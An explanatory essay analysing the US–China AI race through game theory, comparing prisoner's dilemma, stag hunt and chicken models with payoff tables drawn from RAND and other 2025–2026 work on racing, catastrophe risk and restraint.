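# The US–China AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and how mutual distrust becomes self-fulfilling

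## What the race is about and the game theory needed to discuss it

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and between their companies, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments regard AI as critical to their economies and armed forces. Both have also expressed concern about its risks (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026), some of which would extend beyond the country that built the system. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. One of its famous models, the prisoner's dilemma, seems to fit the race. In it, each of two sides does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Capri's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026) applies the model to military AI, arguing that both countries would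 be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other.

Events in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the puzzle. At the White House on September 24, China's president, Xi Jinping, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he also said they had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. In November, President Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, in which he also said that American AI labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce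 Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

The two leaders talk about the danger differently. Trump said in September that AI executives' calls for regulation were a "hoax", and in Shenzhen in November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both governments would rather slow down together than race, so it is contestable whether it applies here.

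### What counts as racing, and who decides

Racing here means developing and deploying AI as fast as possible, and accepting less safety work to stay ahead or catch up. Restraint means limiting AI development to a pace or level that each side would accept if the other kept to it.

A country can race or show restraint at several points. The first is compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. Racing there means adding chips as fast as factories and power grids allow, while restraint would mean capping the total or its growth. The second is training, the long computation that turns data into a model. A limit could cap the size of a training run or delay the next run until the last model passes its tests. The third is deployment, which means releasing a model to the public or putting it to work, and racing there usually means cutting testing short.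 The fourth is military use, where a government decides how much of targeting, cyber operations or command to hand to machines. A country can choose differently at each point. Bessent said the November agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

Restraint in this race means choosing to limit how capable one's AI becomes. China has rules on AI algorithms and training data, and requires labels on AI-generated content. These are real regulations, but a labelling rule doesn't limit how capable the next model may be. A country that builds slowly because it can't get enough chips hasn't chosen to hold back either, and its pace doesn't show what it would do with more.

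The simplest models have two players, "the United States" and "China", but in practice companies build most of the AI. Capri traces much of the drive behind the race to Silicon Valley, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete with each other at least as directly as with anyone in China. They would presumably be racing even if China had no AI industry. The heads of all three have called for governments to take the lead on safety regulation, which is roughly what one would expect from firms that feel unable to slow down alone. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, instead takes AI safety to mean simply that America and its allies win.

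The line between company and state is disputed. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Law enforcement officials added that the firms did so "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations "baseless". Whether or not the allegations are true, officials in one capital may read a company's conduct as government policy in the other. Officials within a government also disagree. Bessent, for example, had voiced differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions before playing them down in November. Treating each country as one player is therefore a simplification, and it works best for decisions that a government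 could impose on its companies.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American models are ahead, and estimates of their lead range from almost nothing to nine months. The Straits Times collected several. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put China three to six months behind. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier (the most advanced models anywhere). Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said in August that China was already winning in open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and might start to dominate at the frontier within a year or so. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s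 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described Chinese models as slipping to as much as nine months behind.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage and a number of months measure different things, and a small difference in score can take a long time to close. The Commerce Department and the Chinese state press also both have a stake in the answer, so an outside check is useful. The research group Epoch AI compares models on a common scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This result covers only one field, and open-weight is not quite the same as Chinese, though Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. A gap of about six to nine months looks better supported than "neck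 and neck", but it is much less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

The gap in chips is far wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also find that the amount of new computing capacity doubles every nine months, as one would expect in a race. The best American chip that Chinese firms may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, under licence. Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few because they are trying to build their own supply chain, and that China is "probably many years behind" on chips. Trade data also suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

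According to Capri, the United States and China together accounted for more than 70 percent of global AI investment in 2025. The figure is a combined total, but if the money is split the way chips are, most of it is American. No third country is close, which supports leaving the others out of the model for now.

China is months behind the United States in AI models but years behind in chips, which gives both sides something to fear. The American lead in models, six to nine months, is short enough for American officials to worry that they would lose it if they paused at all. Chinese officials can look at the chip figures and worry that the lead will become permanent.

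### The race for AGI and the race for military AI

People mean several things by "the AI race". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses no single definition. Its editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. Two of them matter most here.

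The goal of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and beyond that superintelligence, which would far exceed them. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so when Bessent talks about limits on "SI" in the military, he means AI in general.) The race for military AI is about drones, cyber weapons, and targeting and command systems, many of which already exist.

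The stakes in the AGI race differ from those in military AI. Most models of the AGI race assume a large and perhaps permanent prize for arriving first. They also assume a danger to both sides, because a system its makers could not control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival. Military AI has no point at which one side wins. Advantages come in increments and wear off as the rival catches up. The typical danger is an accident that looks like an attack. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, for example, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had struck.

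How well each side can see what the other is doing also varies. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips in large data centres, which can be detected from outside, so Epoch AI can map the world's compute. It is harder to see how good the newest unreleased model is, or whether a lab has found a cheaper way to train. With military AI, even the outward signs are poor. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI overlap heavily and often work identically, so checking a limit would take intrusive access to a rival's military and economic secrets. The November agreement on human involvement is hard to verify, for example, because an officer who makes a decision looks the same from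 outside as one who clicks "approve" on a machine's decision.

An argument that holds for one race can therefore fail for the other. Capri uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe military AI, and applying it to AGI would require a separate argument.

### The game in a two-by-two table

Suppose each country chooses once whether to restrain itself or race, without knowing the other's choice. There are four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one country. In each cell below, the first number is the US payoff and the second is China's.

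| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

By convention, each payoff has a letter. T ("temptation") is the payoff for racing alone, here 4. R ("reward") is what each side gets when both show restraint, here 3. P ("punishment") is what each gets when both race, here 2. S (the "sucker's payoff") is what a side gets for showing restraint while the other races, here 1. For now only the order matters, so 4 is better than 2 but not necessarily twice as good.

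A side's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other side does. If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore its best reply in both cases. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other side might do, so racing is dominant for the United States and, since the table is symmetric, for China.

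A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Both sides racing is an equilibrium, because whichever side switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 1. Both sides restraining is not, because either could move up from 3 to 4 by racing. But both prefer the 3 from joint restraint to the 2 they end up with. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure and is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust matters little in this game. Even if Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would hold back, they would still do better by racing, so reassurance alone would not change their choice.

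Swapping the top two numbers makes joint restraint worth 4 and racing alone worth 3. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it thought a hurried AGI would endanger the winner too. The best reply to racing is still to race, but the best reply to restraint is now restraint. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both sides restrain and one where both race. This game is called the stag hunt, or assurance game, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Making joint racing the worst outcome in the original prisoner's dilemma gives the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way.

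The ranking of the four outcomes determines the game, so an argument over which game the two countries are in is about how their leaders rank those outcomes and what each believes about the other's ranking. In Capri's one-sentence version, both would be safer with restraint, so R is above P, and each speeds up to avoid falling victim, so P is above S. Both rankings also hold in the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma differs because each government would rather race alone than see both restrain. Capri's sentence omits that comparison, which is easy to overlook.

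Much of the expert disagreement is about the values of T, R, P and S. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the long, murky one before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. If she is right, P may not be below R, and there would then be no dilemma. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. James Fearon argues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, nor a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or keep key systems off any network. If he is right, T is lower and S is higher than many people suppose, because winning the race would be worth less and losing it would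 be less terrible. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government might strike out of fear of a disarming attack that is not technically feasible. To explain what governments do, all four payoffs therefore have to reflect what their leaders believe.

The two sides may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose American leaders rank them as in the prisoner's dilemma and Chinese leaders as in the stag hunt. The Americans race whatever they expect China to do. The Chinese leaders see this and race too, because they get 2 if both sides race and 1 if they alone hold back. They would also race if they mistakenly believed that the Americans had prisoner's dilemma preferences.

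### Three claims about why the race happens

Someone who says that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, or that mutual distrust has trapped them, could be making any of three claims. All three predict that both countries will build AI as fast as they can, so the existence of a race doesn't show which claim is correct.

1. The payoffs force the race. Each government would race even if it were certain that the other would restrain, because racing alone is worth more to it than joint restraint. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for breaking a limit or a greater fear of what a hurried system might do.
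2. Beliefs force the race. Each government would restrain if it were sure of the other, but it is not sure, or it doubts that the other is sure of it. Here good information could be enough, if there were a way to supply it.
3. Distrust creates the hostility it expects. A government takes a step that it regards as defensive, the rival reads the step as a threat and answers it, and the answer seems to prove that the first government was right to worry. This claim is about change over time, so the evidence for it has to come from the order of events: what each side wanted and feared before the other moved, and what it did afterwards.

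## Why racing can be each side's best choice whatever the other does

The claim that payoffs alone force the race rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who developed it at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect gets a better deal by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, each does worse than if both had stayed silent.

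Here is the same game for the United States and China, with payoffs that textbooks often use: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The American payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose American officials expect China to hold back. They get 3 if they hold back too and 5 if they race. The extra 2 is the value of having powerful AI that China lacks. Now suppose they expect China to race. They get 0 if they hold back, because China pulls ahead, and 1 if they race. Racing gets them more in both cases, so they race.

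Chinese officials compare the numbers along the rows. If the United States holds back, racing raises China's payoff from 3 to 5 and might turn its deficit into a lead. If the United States races, racing raises China's payoff from 0 to 1 and may at least stop the gap from becoming permanent. So China races as well, and each country gets 1 when both could have had 3. Neither can get back to 3 by itself, because switching to restraint alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

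*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this two-case argument about AI. When competitors hold back, a company or country that accelerates gains the advantage of being first, and a company may take the whole market. When competitors accelerate, a company that holds back risks losing its market for good, and a country risks becoming strategically vulnerable. The paper's example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and restructured twice, partly to raise more money for compute. This is reasonable evidence of pressure on companies, but governments don't need investors, so the argument about countries needs separate support.

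### Why trust does not help

Let q be the probability, as the Americans see it, that China will restrain itself. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, and restraint has an expected payoff of 3q. Racing is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every value of q. This advantage rises from 1 when the Americans are sure that China will race to 2 when they are sure it will restrain itself, so with these payoffs, more trust makes racing *more* attractive.

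This gives a rough way to tell whether someone defending the race has prisoner's dilemma payoffs in mind. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he added that the United States can slow down only as far as China won't catch up. That condition expresses a worry about S, the payoff for restraint while the other side races. Someone with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would not need the condition, because they would want to race even if China stopped.

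President Trump's answer the next day fits the prisoner's dilemma better. He said that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If winning is worth that much, the United States would want to win whether or not China races. But the reporter had asked only whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, so Trump's answer doesn't show what he would choose if China were certain to slow down too.

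### The RAND model

The four payoffs in the table above are assumptions. Abraham and colleagues derive them from the size of the prize, the effect of speed and the danger of rushing.

The model has two identical countries, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a "baseline" and an "accelerated" strategy. Accelerating means going faster by taking resources away from reducing risks. The baseline strategy represents restraint, though a mild form, since a country that chooses it is still building AGI and may well develop it first.

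The country that develops AGI first receives A. The other receives B, which is what it gains by adopting the technology later. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, between 0 and 0.5. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, which includes harm from misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between the great powers.

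Consider a country whose rival is restraining. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain is larger,

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the countries are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. This is the stag hunt.

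In this invented example, the prize is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser, and a country that restrains itself while the other accelerates has a 25 percent chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives one country's payoffs for a small and a larger danger.

| Outcome for one country | Danger c = 1 | Danger c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
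| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both race (P) | 5 | 3 |
| It restrains alone (S) | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1, racing alone beats joint restraint by 7 to 6, so each country would race even if the other held back. With c = 3, joint restraint beats racing alone by 6 to 5. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, by 2 in both columns, because once one country has accelerated, both bear c and the other can't avoid it by holding back. This follows from the model's assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues mention among its limits. If a second racer added much more danger, racing might no longer be the best reply to racing.

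According to the report's summary, cooperation becomes possible when the danger exceeds the first-mover advantage, but the report's formula sets a lower threshold. In the example, the advantage is 8, and any danger above 2 is enough. The multiplier (0.5 − x) can never be more than a half, because even a country that restrains would have had an even chance of winning. Joint restraint could therefore hold even if governments were less frightened than the summary implies they must be.

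The recommendations follow from the two cases. Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to build common knowledge of the global risks, so that each recognises the danger and knows that the other does. They also call for ways to share information and to verify that each side is keeping its commitments. The order matters, because in the prisoner's dilemma case verification would achieve little by itself. A country that could watch its rival restraining, in perfect detail, would still race. (A second version of the model, in which the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI, leaves more room for restraint.)

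Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same payoffs and start from equal positions. Neither is true of the actual race. A country well ahead in chips might win even while being careful. Extra speed would then add little to its chances, so it would have less reason to cut corners.

### How much a rival's progress hurts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, get to the prisoner's dilemma by another route. They suppose that what a country wants in a geopolitical contest is relative capability, and they write its security as

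security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability.

The rivalry coefficient, ψ (psi), measures how much a rival's gain hurts a side compared with how much an equal gain of its own helps. If ψ is 0, the rival's progress does no harm, and if ψ is 1, only the gap between the two sides matters.

Let both countries start with a capability of 100. A year of racing adds 20, and a year's pause adds nothing.

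| ψ | Both pause | Both race | One races alone | One pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 2 | −100 | −120 | −80 | −140 |

If both countries pause, security doesn't change, so the second column also shows its starting level. A country that pauses alone loses 10 points of security when ψ is 0.5, 20 when it is 1 and 40 when it is 2. The more a government minds its rival's progress, the more security it loses by pausing alone.

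In every row of the table, switching from a pause to racing adds 20 to a country's security, whatever the rival does. Racing is dominant even at ψ = 0, because the formula counts a country's own capability as good and includes no danger from it. The value of ψ determines whether racing leaves both countries worse off than if both had paused. At ψ = 0.5, both racing is better for them, so there is no dilemma. The payoffs follow the prisoner's dilemma order, T > R > P > S, only when ψ is above 1, where a rival's gain hurts more than one's own gain helps.

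Catalini and colleagues nonetheless describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma for any ψ above zero, because they add the missing loss separately. In their model, alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore cuts alignment to the minimum it can tolerate, which is less than would be best for the world. The formula explains why nobody wants to pause alone, but the loss from reduced alignment is needed to explain why everyone should regret the race.

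ψ is hard to estimate for the United States and China. In purely military matters it may be close to 1, since one side's gain from a better missile is roughly the other's loss. In medicine it could be negative, because a drug discovered in Shanghai can also cure Americans. An official who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon will therefore find a pause more alarming than one who thinks of it mainly as a source of growth.

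### How large is the first-mover advantage?

The AI race fits the one-shot prisoner's dilemma only if being first brings a large advantage, falling behind is worse than an all-out race, no one can enforce an agreement, and each side in effect decides only once. The first-mover advantage matters most, because without it, racing while the other side holds back (T) would be no better than both sides holding back (R).

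In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake (*The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*). He expects AGI to take over much of AI research and produce vastly more capable successors within about a year. Those successors would then speed up every branch of science and technology, including weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how some analysts fear that AI could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing a missile defence without leaks.

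Such beliefs affect what people recommend. In a series of RAND exercises, participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

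A common objection is that rivals copy quickly. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. It puts the 2026 gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. Espionage could shrink a lead further. Claims that China has already caught up deserve some caution, because developers' own figures tend to flatter. DeepSeek V4 Pro reportedly did worse in private US government tests than DeepSeek's technical report had suggested (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). On published benchmarks, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, seemed to match American models released one to seven weeks earlier, but the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, doubts that the scores settle whether China has caught up.

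Whether a seven-month lead could win anything permanent depends on how fast the technology is moving. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that continued scaling could well bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious military advantage, though it's far from obvious that it would be decisive.

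Fast imitation makes second place more valuable, which raises B in the RAND model and weakens the case for racing. But it also keeps the two countries close, and in a close race a little extra speed is more likely to decide who wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both effects in a model of two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where winning brings no edge, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A smaller advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain, but for any given advantage, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are neck and neck.

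The slow spread of technology through an economy is another reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them. An army with a new drone design still has to build the factory and train the crews. Reaching AGI first is also only one of five races that RAND counts between the two countries. The others are about military power, adoption across the economy, leadership of the world's AI ecosystem and the management of large risks. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on getting them widely used. If most of the benefit comes from use, China could reach AGI second and lose rather little.

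So far, being first has brought a lead of some months and no lasting dominance. A huge advantage would depend on AI accelerating its own development much more than it has yet, and on the leader turning that into military power before the follower copies it or finds a defence. Both are possible, and a government that sees even a modest chance of both happening may still decide to race, because winning could mean dominance over its main rival.

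### Falling behind, enforcement and the single decision

The prisoner's dilemma also needs P to be above S, so that when the other side races, racing and possibly losing is better than holding back. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, according to Roussel and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has less reason to fear that China would race while it held back. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma the United States would still race, because a side does best when it races and its rival holds back.

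A country can also reduce the loss itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Such measures raise S in the opening table. If S rose from 0 to 2, restraint would beat racing against a rival that races, so racing would no longer be dominant. The United States would still prefer to race if China held back, since its payoff would be 5 instead of 3.

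Enforcement would change the payoffs more directly. If some authority could reliably impose a penalty of 3 on any country that raced, racing alone would be worth 2 instead of 5, and racing together would be worth −2 instead of 1. Restraint would still be worth 3 if the other country held back and 0 if it raced, so it would be the better choice in both cases. Courts impose such penalties within a country when someone breaks a contract, but no court can impose them on Washington or Beijing.

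Catalini and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which democracies would jointly bar AI services from their markets unless the services met verifiable safety standards. The threat would influence companies that need foreign customers, but would have much less effect on a military programme that sells nothing abroad. A binding agreement between the two governments also seems a long way off. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Trump called the idea a conspiracy that benefits China and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

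The assumption of a single decision is the least realistic of the four. Companies decide again with every training run, governments revise their policies, and each side can see some of what the other did last time. The assumption is defensible because AGI might end the game. Abraham and colleagues treat its arrival as a one-time event, and if the winner gained lasting dominance, the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate. If a follower built a similar system seven months later, there would be many later rounds and a smaller prize for coming first.

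## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the game

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 measure only who gets ahead. Suppose racing can also end in a disaster, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control, which reduces each country's payoff by L = 20. Let p be the probability of the disaster if one country races, and p₂ the probability if both do. Joint restraint carries no such risk, so R stays at 3. If one country races, both countries' expected payoffs fall by 20p. This includes S, because the country that held back suffers as much from the disaster as the one that raced. If both race, each country's expected payoff falls by 20p₂.

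| p (one races) | p₂ (both race) | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4 | 3 | −0.6 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 15% | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | Chicken |
| 15% | 18% | 2 | 3 | −2.6 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 25% | 2 | 3 | −4 | −3 | Restraint is always best |

With catastrophe risks of 5% and 8%, racing is still each country's best choice whatever the other does. Both therefore still race, and each gets −0.6 instead of the 1 it got in the original dilemma.

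At 5% and 15%, the second racer adds so much danger that a country whose rival is racing does better to hold back (−1) than to race (−2). If the rival holds back, the country still does better to race (4) than to hold back (3). The game is now chicken, with two equilibria in which one country races and the other holds back, and each country wants to be the one that races. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it can't stop, but if both try this, both get −2. Trust can even do harm here, because with these numbers a country races whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

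If the risk of catastrophe is 15% when one country races and 18% when both do, the game is a stag hunt. Racing alone has a payoff of 2, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back prefers the 3 from joint restraint. If its rival races, it races too, because the payoff is −2.6 rather than the −3 from holding back alone. If the risk when both race is 25% instead, restraint is the best reply to either choice, and two governments that believed those numbers would not race.

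Suppose p is the probability of catastrophe if one country races, p₂ is the probability if both race, and L is the loss each country would suffer. If the rival restrains itself, the payoff is 5 − pL for racing and 3 for restraint, so restraint is better when pL is above 2. If the rival races, the payoff is 1 − p₂L for racing and −pL for restraint, so restraint is better when (p₂ − p)L is above 1. With L at 20, the first condition requires p to be above 10%, and the second requires the other country's entry to raise the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if neither condition holds, a stag hunt if only the first holds, and chicken if only the second holds. If both hold, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

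The size of L matters as much as the probabilities. If L were 100, the thresholds would fall to 2% and one percentage point. Two officials could agree on how likely a disaster is and still face different games, because one is thinking of a ruined power grid and the other of human extinction.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues assumes that two reckless countries create no more danger than one, so it can produce a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt but never a game of chicken. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines what depends on that assumption. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design better successors, which design better ones in turn. In Conitzer's game, a player who starts this process gains 1 from it and the other player gains nothing, but both face an expected damage of r.

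Suppose each player can start a process that gains it 1 but does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other does. When r is 3/4, both start and each gets −1/2, though each would have got 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, neither starts. But such processes may be either always fatal or never fatal, without anyone knowing which. A second process then adds no danger, so when r is 3/2 each player does better to start if the other does and to hold back otherwise, which makes the game a stag hunt.

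Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one has already lit a candle, a second adds no risk, so the other may as well light one too. Conitzer thinks it would be crazy for them to end up both burning candles, but suggests that they might do so out of habit, having burned small candles for years before large ones came on the market.

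The truth probably lies between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. If each country's system had an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster, the second system would add 13 points to the total risk, bringing it to 28%. That increase is more than enough to make restraint the best choice in the table above. If the risk depended entirely on one shared fact, such as whether present methods can control a superhuman system, the second system would add almost nothing. Competition may also make each project riskier than it would be alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each model before the next replaces it.

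### The argument that the race is a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a mistake even if the main assumptions of those who favor it are true. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

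The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would leave their country defenceless, they would have reason to attack the project's data centres before it finished. They might not attack if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States probably couldn't hide a project of that size. Chinese leaders might also hold off if they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

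The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would let the rival catch up. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third danger is concentration of power. Whoever controlled an AI system that could defeat any foreign army could also use it against opponents at home, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

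Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both show restraint (R) and 1 if both race (P). If only one races, it gets 2 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). (The printed table gives these values only if the column player's number comes first. Read in the usual order, it makes restraint best whatever the rival does.) In another of their examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

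The argument is weakest on the size of the danger. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only if the expected loss from racing alone exceeds what a country gains by it, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Concentration of power is also not a reason for every leader to avoid racing, since those who expect to hold the power might welcome it. The risk of war supports the argument better because it applies to a country that races alone, and so directly lowers T. But the rival would have to believe in the decisive advantage strongly enough to risk attacking a nuclear power.

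Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question the advantage itself. They start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing and revise them in three steps.

| Step | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs according to supporters of racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they assume | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation lowers risks and brings benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

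The first revision lowers P, the payoff when both countries race, from 2 to 1. It reflects dangers that include takeover by a system with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its makers intend would deal directly with only the takeover. With P at 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the next revision, racing alone and joint restraint are worth the same, so a country still loses nothing by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where R, the payoff for joint restraint, rises to 5. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being feasible and worth having.

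The argument could have been stronger. Most of these dangers would also arise if only one country raced, so they should reduce the payoffs for one-sided racing (T and S) as well as for mutual racing (P). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They take no stand on whether a country should race against a rival that is *certain* to race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than the rival's victory, and they consider such certainty unrealistic.

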